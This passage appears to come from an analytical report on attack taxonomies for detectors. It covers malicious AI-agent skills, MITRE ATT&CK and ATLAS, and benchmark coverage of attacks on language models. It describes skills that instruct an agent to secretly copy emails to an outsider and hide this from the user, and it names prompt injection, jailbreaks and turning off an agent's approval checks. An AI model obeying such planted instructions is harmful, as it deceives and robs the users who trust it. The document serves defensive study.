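Only 15 of the malicious skills (9.5%) used code obfuscation. The researchers labelled 632 instances of malicious patterns, of which 84.2% were in the instruction file and 8.5% were in executable code.

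The 84.2% counts every malicious pattern in the instructions, including commands that anyone who opened the file could see, so it doesn't measure concealment. A better measure is the number of skills that did something a reader couldn't have inferred from the description, which was 115, or 73.2%. The most common way to hide a behaviour was to leave it out of the description. Undocumented network connections made up 47.2% of the hidden behaviours, and actions that happened only under certain conditions made up another 18.4%. Obfuscated code accounted for 11.0%, and instructions hidden in comments or markup for 6.7%.

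Other skills relied on the agent to hide the attack from the user. One told the agent to send a hidden copy of every email to an outside address and not to mention this to the user. The instruction was in plain, unobfuscated English and easy to find, but it worked against anyone who trusted the agent and did not read the file. Another skill was a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill with three added lines that uploaded the user's files. This is similar to padding a spam message with harmless text, but with a higher ratio of harmless to malicious content.

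One actor produced 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each impersonating a different brand, so these percentages partly describe a single campaign. Even if none of the 15 obfuscated skills came from that actor, only 21% of the other 72 would be obfuscated.

The method was also more likely to catch skills that misbehaved openly. Each test run ended after 60 seconds, and in a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. The researchers did not further examine the 94,093 skills that matched none of the patterns. The best-hidden skills are therefore most likely to have been missed, and the true rate of obfuscation could well be higher than 9.5%.

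Liu and colleagues' conclusion that concealment increases with sophistication is partly circular. They report undocumented behaviour in none of the simplest skills and 100% of the most advanced, but their definitions exclude it from the simplest level and require it at the most advanced.

Of the skills, 110 fetched and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, while 16 tried to override the instructions without fetching and running outside code. Thirteen of the 15 obfuscated skills were in the first group and none were in the second. A scanner that looks only for suspicious code would find little in the second group, and one that looks only for manipulative language could miss much of the first.

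### What laboratory families leave out

In a laboratory study, researchers usually start with an item that a detector catches and look for changes that will get it through. The people who published these skills faced no such detector, so the low rate of obfuscation doesn't show that obfuscation is ineffective or that attackers dislike it. If the registries start scanning skills, obfuscation may become more common, and a second snapshot taken afterwards would be much better evidence of how attackers respond.

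The more serious problem is that the usual operations can't describe the most common kind of concealment. Insertion, substitution and recoding all change an original item, but a skill that fails to mention a network connection has no unaltered original, and neither does a text generated with a repetition penalty. Taxonomies need a class for mismatches between what an item does and what its description claims. Reviewers could test for such a mismatch by running the skill and comparing its behaviour with its documentation.

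Field data can also help decide which families to test first, if the counts are interpreted carefully. RAID gives each of its 11 attacks the same prominence, although some are surely much more common than others. Weighting families by the number of malicious skills would give more than half the weight to one prolific publisher. Counting publishers would be fairer, but it would understate the harm a large campaign can do. Laboratory families that are absent from these counts are still worth testing, because attackers can adopt them later.

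The table compares the main families across the four kinds of detector. "Reported" means somebody has described or measured the family in that setting, "possible" is an inference from how the detectors work, and "none" means the family has no real counterpart. Attacks that exploit differences between what people see and what software reads transfer most widely. Recoding doesn't transfer to machine-written text, because human readers would have to decode it. Changes to a generator's settings matter mainly where the detector is meant to identify the generator's output.

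| Attack family | Malware and phishing | Machine-written text | Prompt filters | Agent add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing malicious and benign material | Reported: benign strings or page elements | Possible: human-written passages | Possible: harmless surrounding text | Reported: malicious lines in a copied skill |
| Replacing parts with equivalents | Reported: equivalent instructions | Reported: synonyms and paraphrase | Possible: rewording | Possible: rewording or rewritten code |
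| Recoding | Reported: packing | None: people have to read the text | Reported: encoded requests | Reported: 15 of 157 malicious skills |
| Showing people and software different things | Reported: invisible page elements | Reported: look-alike letters | Reported: invisible text | Reported: instructions in comments or markup |
| Spreading the attack over several items | Possible: several cooperating programs | None: each part is still machine-written | Reported: several messages | Reported: skills with complementary tasks |
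| Changing a generator's settings | Possible: rebuilding from source code | Reported: repetition penalty | None: the filter looks for harmful requests, not their origin | None: the harm lies in what the skill does |
| Addressing an AI reader | Reported: text aimed at AI analysts | Possible: if a language model is the detector | Reported: prompt injection | Reported: orders to keep secrets from the user |
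| Acting only under certain conditions | Possible: delayed or triggered behaviour | None: text does not act | Possible: instructions that apply later | Reported: conditional triggers |
| Leaving behaviour out of the description | Possible: a program with undisclosed functions | None: text has no separate behaviour | None: the request itself has to reach the model | Reported: undocumented connections |

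## How MITRE's frameworks were adapted to attacks on detectors

The families in that table describe how attackers change an item or hide what it does. Security teams usually classify attacks by the tactics and techniques in ATT&CK instead. MITRE designed ATT&CK for intrusions into computer networks, where an attacker steals a password or moves from one machine to the next. It had no obvious category for attackers who train a substitute model on their own computers and use it to alter malware. MITRE's main response was to build a second catalogue, ATLAS.

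### How ATT&CK is organized

ATT&CK has separate parts for company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. Each part is a matrix with a column for each tactic, listing the techniques that serve it. Many techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. The part for company networks, called Enterprise, is by far the largest. According to MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out on 13 October 2026 and has 15 Enterprise tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also has entries for 178 attacker groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns, which show who has used which technique.

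MITRE describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, and it normally adds a technique because a public report shows a real attacker using it. This rule excludes methods that work only in theory, along with much of the research on learned detectors.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and other organizations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which described attacks on machine learning in ATT&CK's format. MITRE renamed it ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, in 2021.

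MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), the notes on an early release, lists 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, along with several techniques it needed for case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques as of September 2025. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

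Releases have also become more frequent. MITRE updated ATLAS 18 times between June 2021 and October 2025, or about once every three months. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now releases updates monthly. They also describe a project in which 16 companies, including banks, security vendors and Microsoft, helped add or revise material. The project focused on language models and AI agents, and produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

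The part of ATLAS that deals with conventional detectors has hardly grown. Its main entry, Evade AI Model, dates from May 2021 and still has no sub-techniques. The entry on preparing altered inputs has five sub-techniques, all from May 2021.

Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 current tactics have a field linking them to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model. These two tactics are ATLAS's main structural addition to ATT&CK, and they record the same things as the knowledge and access axes in academic taxonomies.

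### What ATLAS files under Defense Evasion

The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS links 15 techniques to the tactic Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007). MITRE defines the tactic as trying to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. At least seven of the 15 techniques fit that definition poorly.

| Technique | What the attacker tries to get past | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
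| Evade AI Model | A predictive model, such as a malware detector | Predictive AI |
| LLM Jailbreak | A language model's own safeguards | Generative and agentic AI |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | People, filters on prompts, and other detectors | Generative and agentic AI |
| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | The user who reads the model's answer | Generative and agentic AI |
| False RAG Entry Injection | Tools that monitor the documents a model retrieves | Generative and agentic AI |
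| Impersonation | A person's judgement | Company systems in general |
| Masquerading | Users and security tools | Company systems in general |

Within ATLAS's Defense Evasion tactic, only the technique called Evade AI Model is specifically about models that classify things. A jailbreak gets past a chatbot's safeguards, which may not include a detector, and impersonation deceives a person. In another technique, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, an attacker publishes a harmless package and replaces it with a malicious version once enough people use it. Counting the tactic's entries would therefore greatly overstate how much ATLAS contains about evading detectors in the strict sense.

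MITRE files some attacks on detectors under other tactics. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data, for example, is under Impact, the tactic for damaging AI systems or people's confidence in them. This technique covers flooding a system with material that makes it raise more alarms, which wastes analysts' time. RedHerring's false alarms would fit this technique.

MITRE classifies prompt injection under Execution, even when the model reading the text is used to analyse malware. The case study of the program that Check Point found lists Defense Evasion among the attacker's aims, but a defender who looks only at the techniques linked to Defense Evasion would still miss prompt injection.

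### Evade AI Model and the techniques that feed it

Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) covers two ways of fooling a model. An attacker can alter an input so that the model misidentifies its contents, which requires another technique, Craft Adversarial Data. Or the attacker can use Generate Deepfakes to make a false face or voice for a model that expects a real one. Both preparatory techniques come under AI Attack Staging, so ATLAS lists making the altered input or deepfake separately from using it.

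The technique Evade AI Model falls under three tactics. Malware that gets past a scanner achieves Defense Evasion, and a deepfake that gets past a face login achieves Initial Access. The third, Impact, would fit a case where the wrong classification is itself the damage.

Two case studies concern deepfakes. In one, the red team of iProov, a face-verification company, used face-swapped images to get past a mobile identity check, including its test for a live person. The other describes ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for opening fraudulent accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services. Under the biometrics standard, someone who uses a deepfake to log in as another person is an impostor, but someone who invents a person to open a new account is neither an impostor nor a concealer, because there is no existing record to match or avoid.

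MITRE restricts both Evade AI Model and Craft Adversarial Data to predictive AI. An analyst who filters ATLAS for generative AI therefore won't find either entry, even if the detector is a language model. NIST's division between predictive and generative systems creates the same gap.

Craft Adversarial Data has five sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | How the attacker prepares the item | Maturity |
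|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization | Calculates the change from the model itself | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Works out the change by querying the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Transfer | Calculates the change on a substitute model | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification | Changes the item by hand, often by trial and error | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adds a signal that a poisoned model has learned to react to | Demonstrated |

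Most of these categories depend on what the attacker has access to, and none describes what changes in the item. The two altered spam messages would usually get identical labels, Manual Modification followed by Evade AI Model, so a defender can't use ATLAS to choose a remedy. The categories also overlap. A spammer who reads a filter's weights and then adds words by hand could come under either White-Box Optimization or Manual Modification.

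### How much evidence an entry needs

ATLAS includes techniques with weaker evidence than ATT&CK requires, but since September 2025 its data has labeled each technique's maturity. MITRE uses *Feasible* for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* techniques have worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and attackers have used *Realized* techniques in real incidents. Readers who want ATT&CK's standard of evidence can use only the Realized entries.

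The labels on Craft Adversarial Data's sub-techniques are consistent with Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about real attackers. Only Manual Modification is marked Realized, while the three sub-techniques that use optimization are merely Demonstrated. This isn't independent confirmation, because ATLAS uses the same researchers' phishing pages as a case study.

An attack can count as realized without defeating the whole defence. In the phishing case, MITRE reports that attackers altered brand logos and got past the model that looks for visual similarity to known brands. Other components of the system still flagged the pages, so the case study's title sensibly calls the evasion "attempted". ATLAS also counts ProKYC as an incident, although the case study describes how a criminal could use the tool rather than a particular fraud.

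A technique can also have a higher label than any of its sub-techniques. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its three sub-techniques are only Demonstrated. The labels don't always match the techniques' descriptions either. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is marked Feasible, the lowest level, yet its description cites reports of real frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE added that entry in April 2026, so the label may need correcting. Reading the case studies behind a technique is safer than relying on its label.

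### Why ATT&CK split Defense Evasion

ATLAS took the name Defense Evasion from ATT&CK, which has since dropped it. Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, split the Enterprise tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2026), list this first among the biggest changes.

The security company Positive Technologies, in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, distinguishes Stealth from Defense Impairment by the attacker's intent. In Stealth, the attacker hides or blends in with normal activity, and the security tools keep running but fail to detect the threat. In Defense Impairment, the attacker disrupts the tools, for example by shutting them down or deleting logs.

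The split is useful because the two problems need different responses, and under the old tactic both could appear in the same column. If malware gets past a working scanner, the defender has to improve the scanner's features or model. If the attacker has switched the scanner off, a better model won't help, and the defender needs an alarm that goes off when the scanner stops reporting.

Stealth and Defense Impairment correspond roughly to evasion and impairment as defined earlier, but ATT&CK classifies techniques by what the attacker was trying to do, whereas the second-item test is based on what happened to the detector. Suppose an attacker sets an antivirus program to ignore one folder and puts malware in it. The program still runs and the attacker wants to hide, which suggests Stealth. But the attacker has changed a security setting, and any other malware in that folder would also go unnoticed,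 which suggests Defense Impairment. ATT&CK lists some techniques under both tactics to allow for such cases.

An attack's intent can be easier to establish than its effect. SentinelLABS could describe the purpose of the fake system messages in macOS.Gaslight without showing that they worked. Knowing the purpose may be enough to classify the attack under a tactic, but a defender can't tell from it whether the AI analyst can still examine the next file.

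### What happened to Impair Defenses

The old tactic included a technique called Impair Defenses (T1562), with sub-techniques for particular ways of disabling security tools. MITRE revoked it because Defense Impairment now covers the same ground as a whole tactic. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, lists the main changes:

| Before version 19 | From version 19 |
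|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Stealth (TA0005) or Defense Impairment (TA0112), with a few techniques moved to other tactics |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques (T1562.001 and T1562.006) | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) |
| Other sub-techniques of Impair Defenses | New numbers under Defense Impairment |

MITRE gave Stealth the old tactic's number, TA0005. This helps software that relies on the number existing, but the number now refers to a narrower tactic.

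Companies that attach ATT&CK labels to their detection rules have to revise those labels. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to remap the ones they wrote. Some of this work is mechanical, and Positive Technologies notes that MITRE published a file matching old entries to new ones. A rule labelled T1562.001, for instance, should now be labelled T1685. For other rules under the old tactic, someone has to decide whether the behaviour avoids detection, disables a defence, or now belongs under another tactic.

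Old alerts are harder to deal with because, in Elastic's software, each alert keeps a copy of the label its rule had at the time, so remapping the rule affects only new alerts. Suppose a company has 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, of which 60 concern hiding and 40 concern disabled tools. After it remaps its rules, a chart of TA0005 alerts drops from 100 to 60, even if the attackers haven't changed their behavior. Elastic suggests searching for both TA0005 and TA0112 to keep the old and new alerts together. This restores the total in the example, but it would miss alerts whose techniques moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

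A rule still works if its owner forgets to remap it, but Elastic's chart of ATT&CK coverage leaves out custom rules whose labels refer to retired tactics or techniques. The chart can therefore show a gap where a working rule exists.

### ATLAS has not followed

The July 2026 release of ATLAS came three months after the split, but it still has a single Defense Evasion tactic that links to TA0005, which is now called Stealth. Stealth fits Evade AI Model reasonably well, since the detector keeps running and misses the item. It fits less well with another technique under Defense Evasion, which covers unauthorized changes to an AI agent's prompts, tools, security settings and approval requirements. Turning off an agent's approval checks looks much more like Defense Impairment.

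MITRE has good reason not to copy the split automatically, because most of the ATLAS techniques under Defense Evasion involve hiding or deceiving, and a separate column for impairment might be nearly empty at first. But that column could include the chaff data technique from Impact, and it would let defenders record attacks like RedHerring alongside attacks that disable a detector. If MITRE keeps the single tactic, ATLAS should at least reference both TA0005 and TA0112.

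### Three ways to adapt a framework

The simplest way to adapt a framework is to add entries to it. Version 19 of ATT&CK added a technique in which attackers use invisible Unicode characters to hide malicious content in files, scripts or text. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes the aim as evading visual inspection and basic static analysis. Version 20 added techniques that target AI or use it. A new entry reaches everyone who already uses the framework, but it has to fit the existing columns and meet the same standard of evidence.

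Building a *companion matrix* removes those limits. ATLAS could add columns for model access and attack staging, and it could include laboratory attacks that ATT&CK would have excluded. But users have to consult two catalogues, and a single method can be split between them. For example, ATT&CK has its new entry for invisible characters, but using the same characters to hide instructions from a prompt filter would come under ATLAS's LLM Prompt Obfuscation. The ATLAS entry has no field that points to the ATT&CK one.

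The remaining way to adapt a framework is to write a *crosswalk*, a table that matches its entries to those in another framework or in an earlier version of the same one. MITRE's file for the move to version 19 is a crosswalk, and the fields in ATLAS that point to ATT&CK are in effect one too. A crosswalk adds no new attacks, but it lets people who use different frameworks compare their records.

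A good crosswalk also states whether two entries are equivalent or one is broader than the other, but the ATT&CK reference fields in ATLAS contain only a number and a web link. ATLAS's entries for preprint repositories and technical blogs both point to the same ATT&CK technique as their parent, Search Open Technical Databases, so neither can be an exact match. Evade AI Model has no ATT&CK reference, so it connects to ATT&CK only through its tactic, whose link has changed meaning.

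The three approaches work best together. An attack that any intruder might use, such as hiding text with invisible characters, belongs in the main framework, while training a substitute model belongs in the companion matrix. The crosswalk lets an analyst describe one intrusion that includes both, and it must be checked whenever a new version of the framework or the matrix is published.

### A framework built from papers

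In *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge*, Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022) of the Rochester Institute of Technology propose a framework called AI/ML ATT&CK. It is not a MITRE product, and it shares ATT&CK's name but little of its design. They wanted to help AI engineers with no security background choose attacks for testing and defences against them.

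They searched two databases of computer science papers for work published between 2000 and 2021 and found 20,321 results. Screening by title left 3,329, and screening by abstract left 860, from which they compiled 102 attacks, 65 defences and 105 software tools. They excluded reports, which are the main source for ATT&CK, so their catalogue is good evidence of what researchers have studied but can't show what criminals do.

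Users find an attack by following a decision tree. They answer questions about such things as the attacker's goal and level of access, and reach one of 26 scenarios with suitable attacks and tools. This is more helpful than ATLAS for an engineer who needs to test a model but doesn't know where to begin. ATLAS is better for describing an incident, because its tactics cover what the attacker did before and after the evasion. Fazelnia and colleagues report promising results from a user study that they describe as limited in scope.

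In MITRE's ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, but in AI/ML ATT&CK (2022) the tactics are three kinds of attack: poisoning, evasion and "exploratory" attacks. Exploratory attacks steal information about the model or its training data. The 2006 scheme by Barreno and colleagues also counts evasion as exploratory, so a spam message padded to evade a filter is an exploratory attack in that scheme but not in AI/ML ATT&CK.

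The framework divides evasion into four types: reducing the model's confidence, causing any wrong answer, forcing a chosen answer for any input, and forcing a chosen answer for certain inputs. These distinctions make sense for an image classifier with a thousand possible answers, but most detectors have only two. An attacker who wants a malicious file to pass needs the answer "benign", so for them the last three types are practically the same. Reducing the detector's confidence is not evasion if the score stays above the threshold.

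Neither ATLAS nor AI/ML ATT&CK distinguishes the two altered spam messages, because ATLAS classifies attacks by how the attacker prepared the item and AI/ML ATT&CK classifies them by which wrong answer the model gave.

### Mapping an attack on a malware detector

ATLAS has listed Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of malware classifier since October 2021, under the title *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks*. In the gray-box version, the attacker knows how the product computes features and can scan any file, but does not have the model. The mapping below applies the definitions in the July 2026 release to each step of that attack. It is not MITRE's own list of steps for the case.

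| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the product that contains the detector | AI-Enabled Product or Service | AI Model Access | Realized |
| 2. Learn how it computes features | Discover AI Artifacts (closest match) | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| 3. Collect malicious and harmless files | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
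| 4. Scan the files and train a substitute on the verdicts | Create Proxy AI Model: Train Proxy via Replication | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| 5. Use the substitute's gradients to alter malware | Craft Adversarial Data: Black-Box Transfer | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| 6. Check the altered files against the original model | Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| 7. Get the altered malware past the model | Evade AI Model | Defense Evasion | Realized |

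Step 2 is the weakest match. Discover AI Artifacts covers searching a victim's system for models, training data, the software that runs them and similar items. An attacker who takes apart their own copy of an antivirus product is doing something similar, but not on a victim's system. In step 3, Kaspersky already had plenty of files, whereas an outside attacker would have to collect them from public sources, as the technique assumes.

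Steps 6 and 7 were the same event in the study. The researchers ran the altered files against the original network and counted how many it missed, but they didn't send malware to anybody. A strict analyst could therefore stop at Verify Attack. Including Evade AI Model is also defensible because the network misclassified the files, as long as readers don't take the label to mean that malware got past the whole product.

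The only techniques in the table with the maturity label Realized are the first and the last, getting access to a product and evading a model. Every step in between, including all the machine learning, is only Demonstrated. MITRE thus has evidence of real attackers evading models, but its labels don't show that any of them used a substitute model to do it.

The white-box version skips most of the middle steps. The attacker has Full AI Model Access, uses White-Box Optimization to alter the malware, and then carries out the last two steps. ATLAS has no sub-technique for gray-box attacks, so the version with the substitute is classified as Black-Box Transfer. This label does not show that the attacker knew the features, which Kaspersky had treated as the difference between its gray-box and black-box scenarios.

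The order of the columns doesn't match the order of the attack either. MITRE places Defense Evasion eighth in the matrix and AI Attack Staging thirteenth, but an attacker has to prepare the altered file before using it to evade the detector. A mapping of an attack should therefore number the steps, as in the table.

The mapping also omits how the attacker changed the input. Kaspersky's attack added sections and strings to a program, but an attack that reordered packets to fool a network detector could get the same labels for steps 4 to 7. To make the record useful for repairing the detector, the analyst has to add the operation (here, insertion) and the stage at which detection failed (here, the model), which ATLAS doesn't require.

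## What a mapping shows and what it misses

The labels on Kaspersky's attack record what the attacker needed and in what order. Security teams often use mappings to measure their defenses as well. They label each detection rule with an ATT&CK technique and report the share of techniques that have at least one rule as their coverage. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Slides by Virkud and colleagues summarize the likely misreading of coverage as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure".

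### What mappings do well

A mapping makes gaps in coverage easy to see. Virkud and colleagues collected 2,251 labelled rules from three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques. Together, the products had rules for only four of the ten techniques in Reconnaissance and two of the seven in Resource Development, the tactic that covers preparations such as acquiring servers. Someone reading the rules one at a time would probably miss these gaps.

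A mapping also shows where evasion comes in a longer attack. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes Attack Flow, a MITRE language for recording how attackers combine techniques, use one step to prepare for another, and recover from failures. This matters for detectors because the last step may be the hardest to stop. A company that can't prevent altered malware from fooling its model may still be able to notice or limit the earlier mass scanning that an attacker uses to train a substitute model.

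Shared labels also let teams compare their work. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) compares four public collections of rules by counting how many rules each has for every technique. The collections use different formats, so comparing them without the labels would mean reading thousands of rules.

### An audit of tests for language models

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses a mapping to look for attacks on language models that public benchmarks leave untested.

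The mapping began with 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026, taken from a database run by Promptfoo. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read each paper and listed the specific attacks on finished models, ignoring attacks on training. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 papers. Merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521. The worst case was GCG, a method that computes strings of characters to add to a prompt, which appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

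The researchers sorted the attacks into 507 types. The papers contained at least one attack of 401 of these types, and the researchers added the other 106 from the wider literature or by working out what an attacker could do. Gemini did about 95% of the sorting. Two experts reviewed 200 of its decisions, and the team reports 92% accuracy. In a separate check of 13 papers, Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks described, and the nine it missed were all lesser known.

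The collection of papers is far from complete. An independent survey cited 26 papers that should have qualified, but the collection included only eight of them. The taxonomy still covered the attacks from the other 18 because papers in the collection cited them, so the list of attack types is probably more complete than the list of papers.

Each type then went into one cell of a matrix, with the attacker's possible targets as rows and the defences an attack gets around as columns. "Instructions" means overriding the instructions that should take priority, and "persuasion" means talking the model out of its safety training. Obfuscation gets past input filters. "Other media" covers images and sound that avoid safeguards designed for text. Indirect injection hides instructions in outside data, and attacks on model internals interfere with the model's computations.

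The table gives the number of attack types in each cell and, in brackets, whether any of the three main benchmarks tests that cell.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Other media | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (partly) | 108 (yes) | 125 (yes) | 53 (partly) | 0 (no) | 13 (no) |
| Unauthorized actions | 9 (no) | 4 (no) | 2 (no) | 8 (no) | 45 (yes) | 0 (no) |
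| Stolen information | 10 (no) | 8 (no) | 4 (no) | 0 (no) | 0 (yes) | 13 (no) |
| Disrupted service | 13 (no) | 2 (no) | 1 (no) | 0 (no) | 4 (no) | 7 (no) |

HarmBench, which tries 18 attack methods on a set of harmful requests, covers the four tested cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents, both cover the same two cells under indirect injection. Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or four if partly tested cells are excluded. Three further benchmarks added no cells. Only HarmBench has no cells in common with the other two main benchmarks, although the paper says this of all three.

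No benchmark tests anything in the bottom row or the last column. In the bottom row, an attack called OverThink made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) while still answering correctly. A benchmark that checks only for harmful output would miss this, so filling the gap requires measuring cost and delay, not just adding prompts. The last column is harder to judge. One attack there succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG, but testing that column requires access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted chatbot usually don't have.

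Some of the zeros are doubtful. According to the table, no known attack type uses indirect injection to steal information, yet InjecAgent includes 32 attacker cases that do. Iyer and colleagues also acknowledge that their papers include attacks that use video to make a model generate far too much text, but these attacks ended up in neighbouring cells. An empty cell is a good reason to look for missing attacks or tests, but the classification may have created it.

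### The same rules, 80% or 10%

Suppose a framework has ten techniques, and an attacker can carry out each one by eight procedures. A company has rules for eight of the techniques, but each rule catches only one procedure. Then

coverage by technique = 8 / 10 = 80%,

coverage by procedure = 8 / (10 × 8) = 10%.

Both figures are correct, but neither is the share of attacks that the company would detect, which depends on how often attackers use each procedure. If they use all 80 procedures equally often, the rules catch 10% of uses. If the techniques are equally common and each rule catches the procedure that makes up 90% of its technique's use, the rules catch 72%. An attacker who knows the rules and can use any procedure will choose one that no rule catches.

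An intrusion usually takes several steps, which helps the defender because one alarm may be enough to expose it. With five steps, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice, the detections are rarely independent, since an attacker who avoids one alarm probably knows how to avoid others. The defender gets only one chance to catch a spammer who has to get past a single filter.

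The benchmark audit shows with real data how much coverage depends on the denominator. The three main benchmarks cover 25% of the cells, but those cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, or about 81%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because an understudied threat will have few types whether or not it is dangerous. A more basic problem is that the 81% figure counts all 125 types in the top obfuscation cell as covered, although HarmBench tests that cell only with automated methods that produce strings of characters. Encoded requests also count as obfuscation, and a filter can need a different defence against them.

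The step from "we cover the framework" to "we would detect the attacks" depends on four assumptions, all of which have problems. They are that the framework lists all the relevant attacks, that each entry describes one kind of behaviour, that catching one procedure means catching the technique, and that different people would assign the same labels.

### Attacks that are not on the list

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sort attacks on AI into eleven types and match them to entries in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. They name five attacks that ATLAS did not show:

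- attribute inference, which deduces private details about people in the training data
- property inference, which deduces general facts about that data
- prompt stealing, which reconstructs the prompt behind an output
- adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains a model for harmful purposes
- Rowhammer, which changes a model by causing errors in the computer's memory

A company could have covered every entry in ATLAS at the time and still had no defence against any of these. ATLAS has grown considerably since, so it may now cover some of them.

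None of the five is a way to evade a detector. The guide matches evasion to three ATLAS entries, including Evade AI Model, which suggests that ATLAS had no gap there. But the guide treats evasion as a single type, so padding a spam message and misspelling a word in it fall in the same row. Comparing two frameworks can reveal an attack that only one lists, but not a distinction that both miss.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) criticize ATLAS more broadly in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They rate several frameworks on seven dimensions, giving ATLAS a "Yes" for AI security, "Partial" for the AI lifecycle and the supply chain, and "No" for harmful content, systems of several agents and tools, attacks that combine media, and integration of all these areas. They also object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and that it doesn't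 prescribe controls.

Cisco rates its own framework "Yes" on all seven dimensions, so these ratings are not independent. The objection about documented attacks is fair, although ATLAS accepts attacks that have worked only in research. The "No" for agents and tools looks out of date, because the July 2026 release covers changes to an agent's tools and settings.

Cisco's framework also appears to be incomplete. It has 112 sub-techniques, and its Adversarial Evasion objective covers attacks that adapt to a particular environment, tool, defence or model. But no entry has a name that clearly fits the oldest kind of evasion in the field, altering a spam message or malicious file to lower a classifier's score.

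A framework can also list attacks that a product has no good way to detect. Virkud and colleagues found 53 techniques, 27.7% of ATT&CK at the time, for which none of the three commercial products had a rule. They judged that 21 of them lacked an effective detection method, and MITRE's own descriptions admitted as much for 14. Thirteen targeted systems other than the computers that these products monitor, and eight involved outside websites or services. (Some techniques had more than one reason.)

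One of the 53 is Execution Guardrails, in which malware runs only if it finds the conditions its author expects. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding a rule for this technique, but the rule might mostly produce false alarms. Complete coverage is therefore a poor target, even for a vendor with unlimited time to write rules.

### Entries that are not one kind of behaviour

Administrators and attackers often do the same things. Sundar's examples are compressing files and running ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) calls these *ambiguous techniques* because observing one is not enough to tell whether the person doing it is malicious. A rule that flags every compressed file covers a technique completely but hardly helps anyone find an attack.

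The Center for Threat-Informed Defense addresses this problem by adding context, distinguishing between peripheral context, chain-level context (the other steps in a sequence) and context specific to the technique. The Center (2026) later worked out the minimum data a defender needs to detect a technique. Several log sources may meet that minimum, so its *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* ranks them on seven measures, including noise, timeliness, robustness and cost.

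Learned detectors have the same problem. A mapping could correctly list a detector as able to find packed programs even if it flagged legitimate packed programs as malware, as some of the detectors trained by Aghakhani and colleagues did.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed MITRE's tests of security products and found that products' ability to detect the same technique varied widely. Evade AI Model is an extreme case because it includes both altered malware and deepfakes. A company could test its face login against deepfakes and mark the entry as covered without knowing whether its malware scanner detects altered malware.

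Conversely, one behaviour can fill several entries. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning has three identifiers in NIST's taxonomy, so a defender who detects it could claim three entries for the same work. Cisco's framework lists obfuscation separately under direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks, so a filter that decodes one common encoding might count towards all three.

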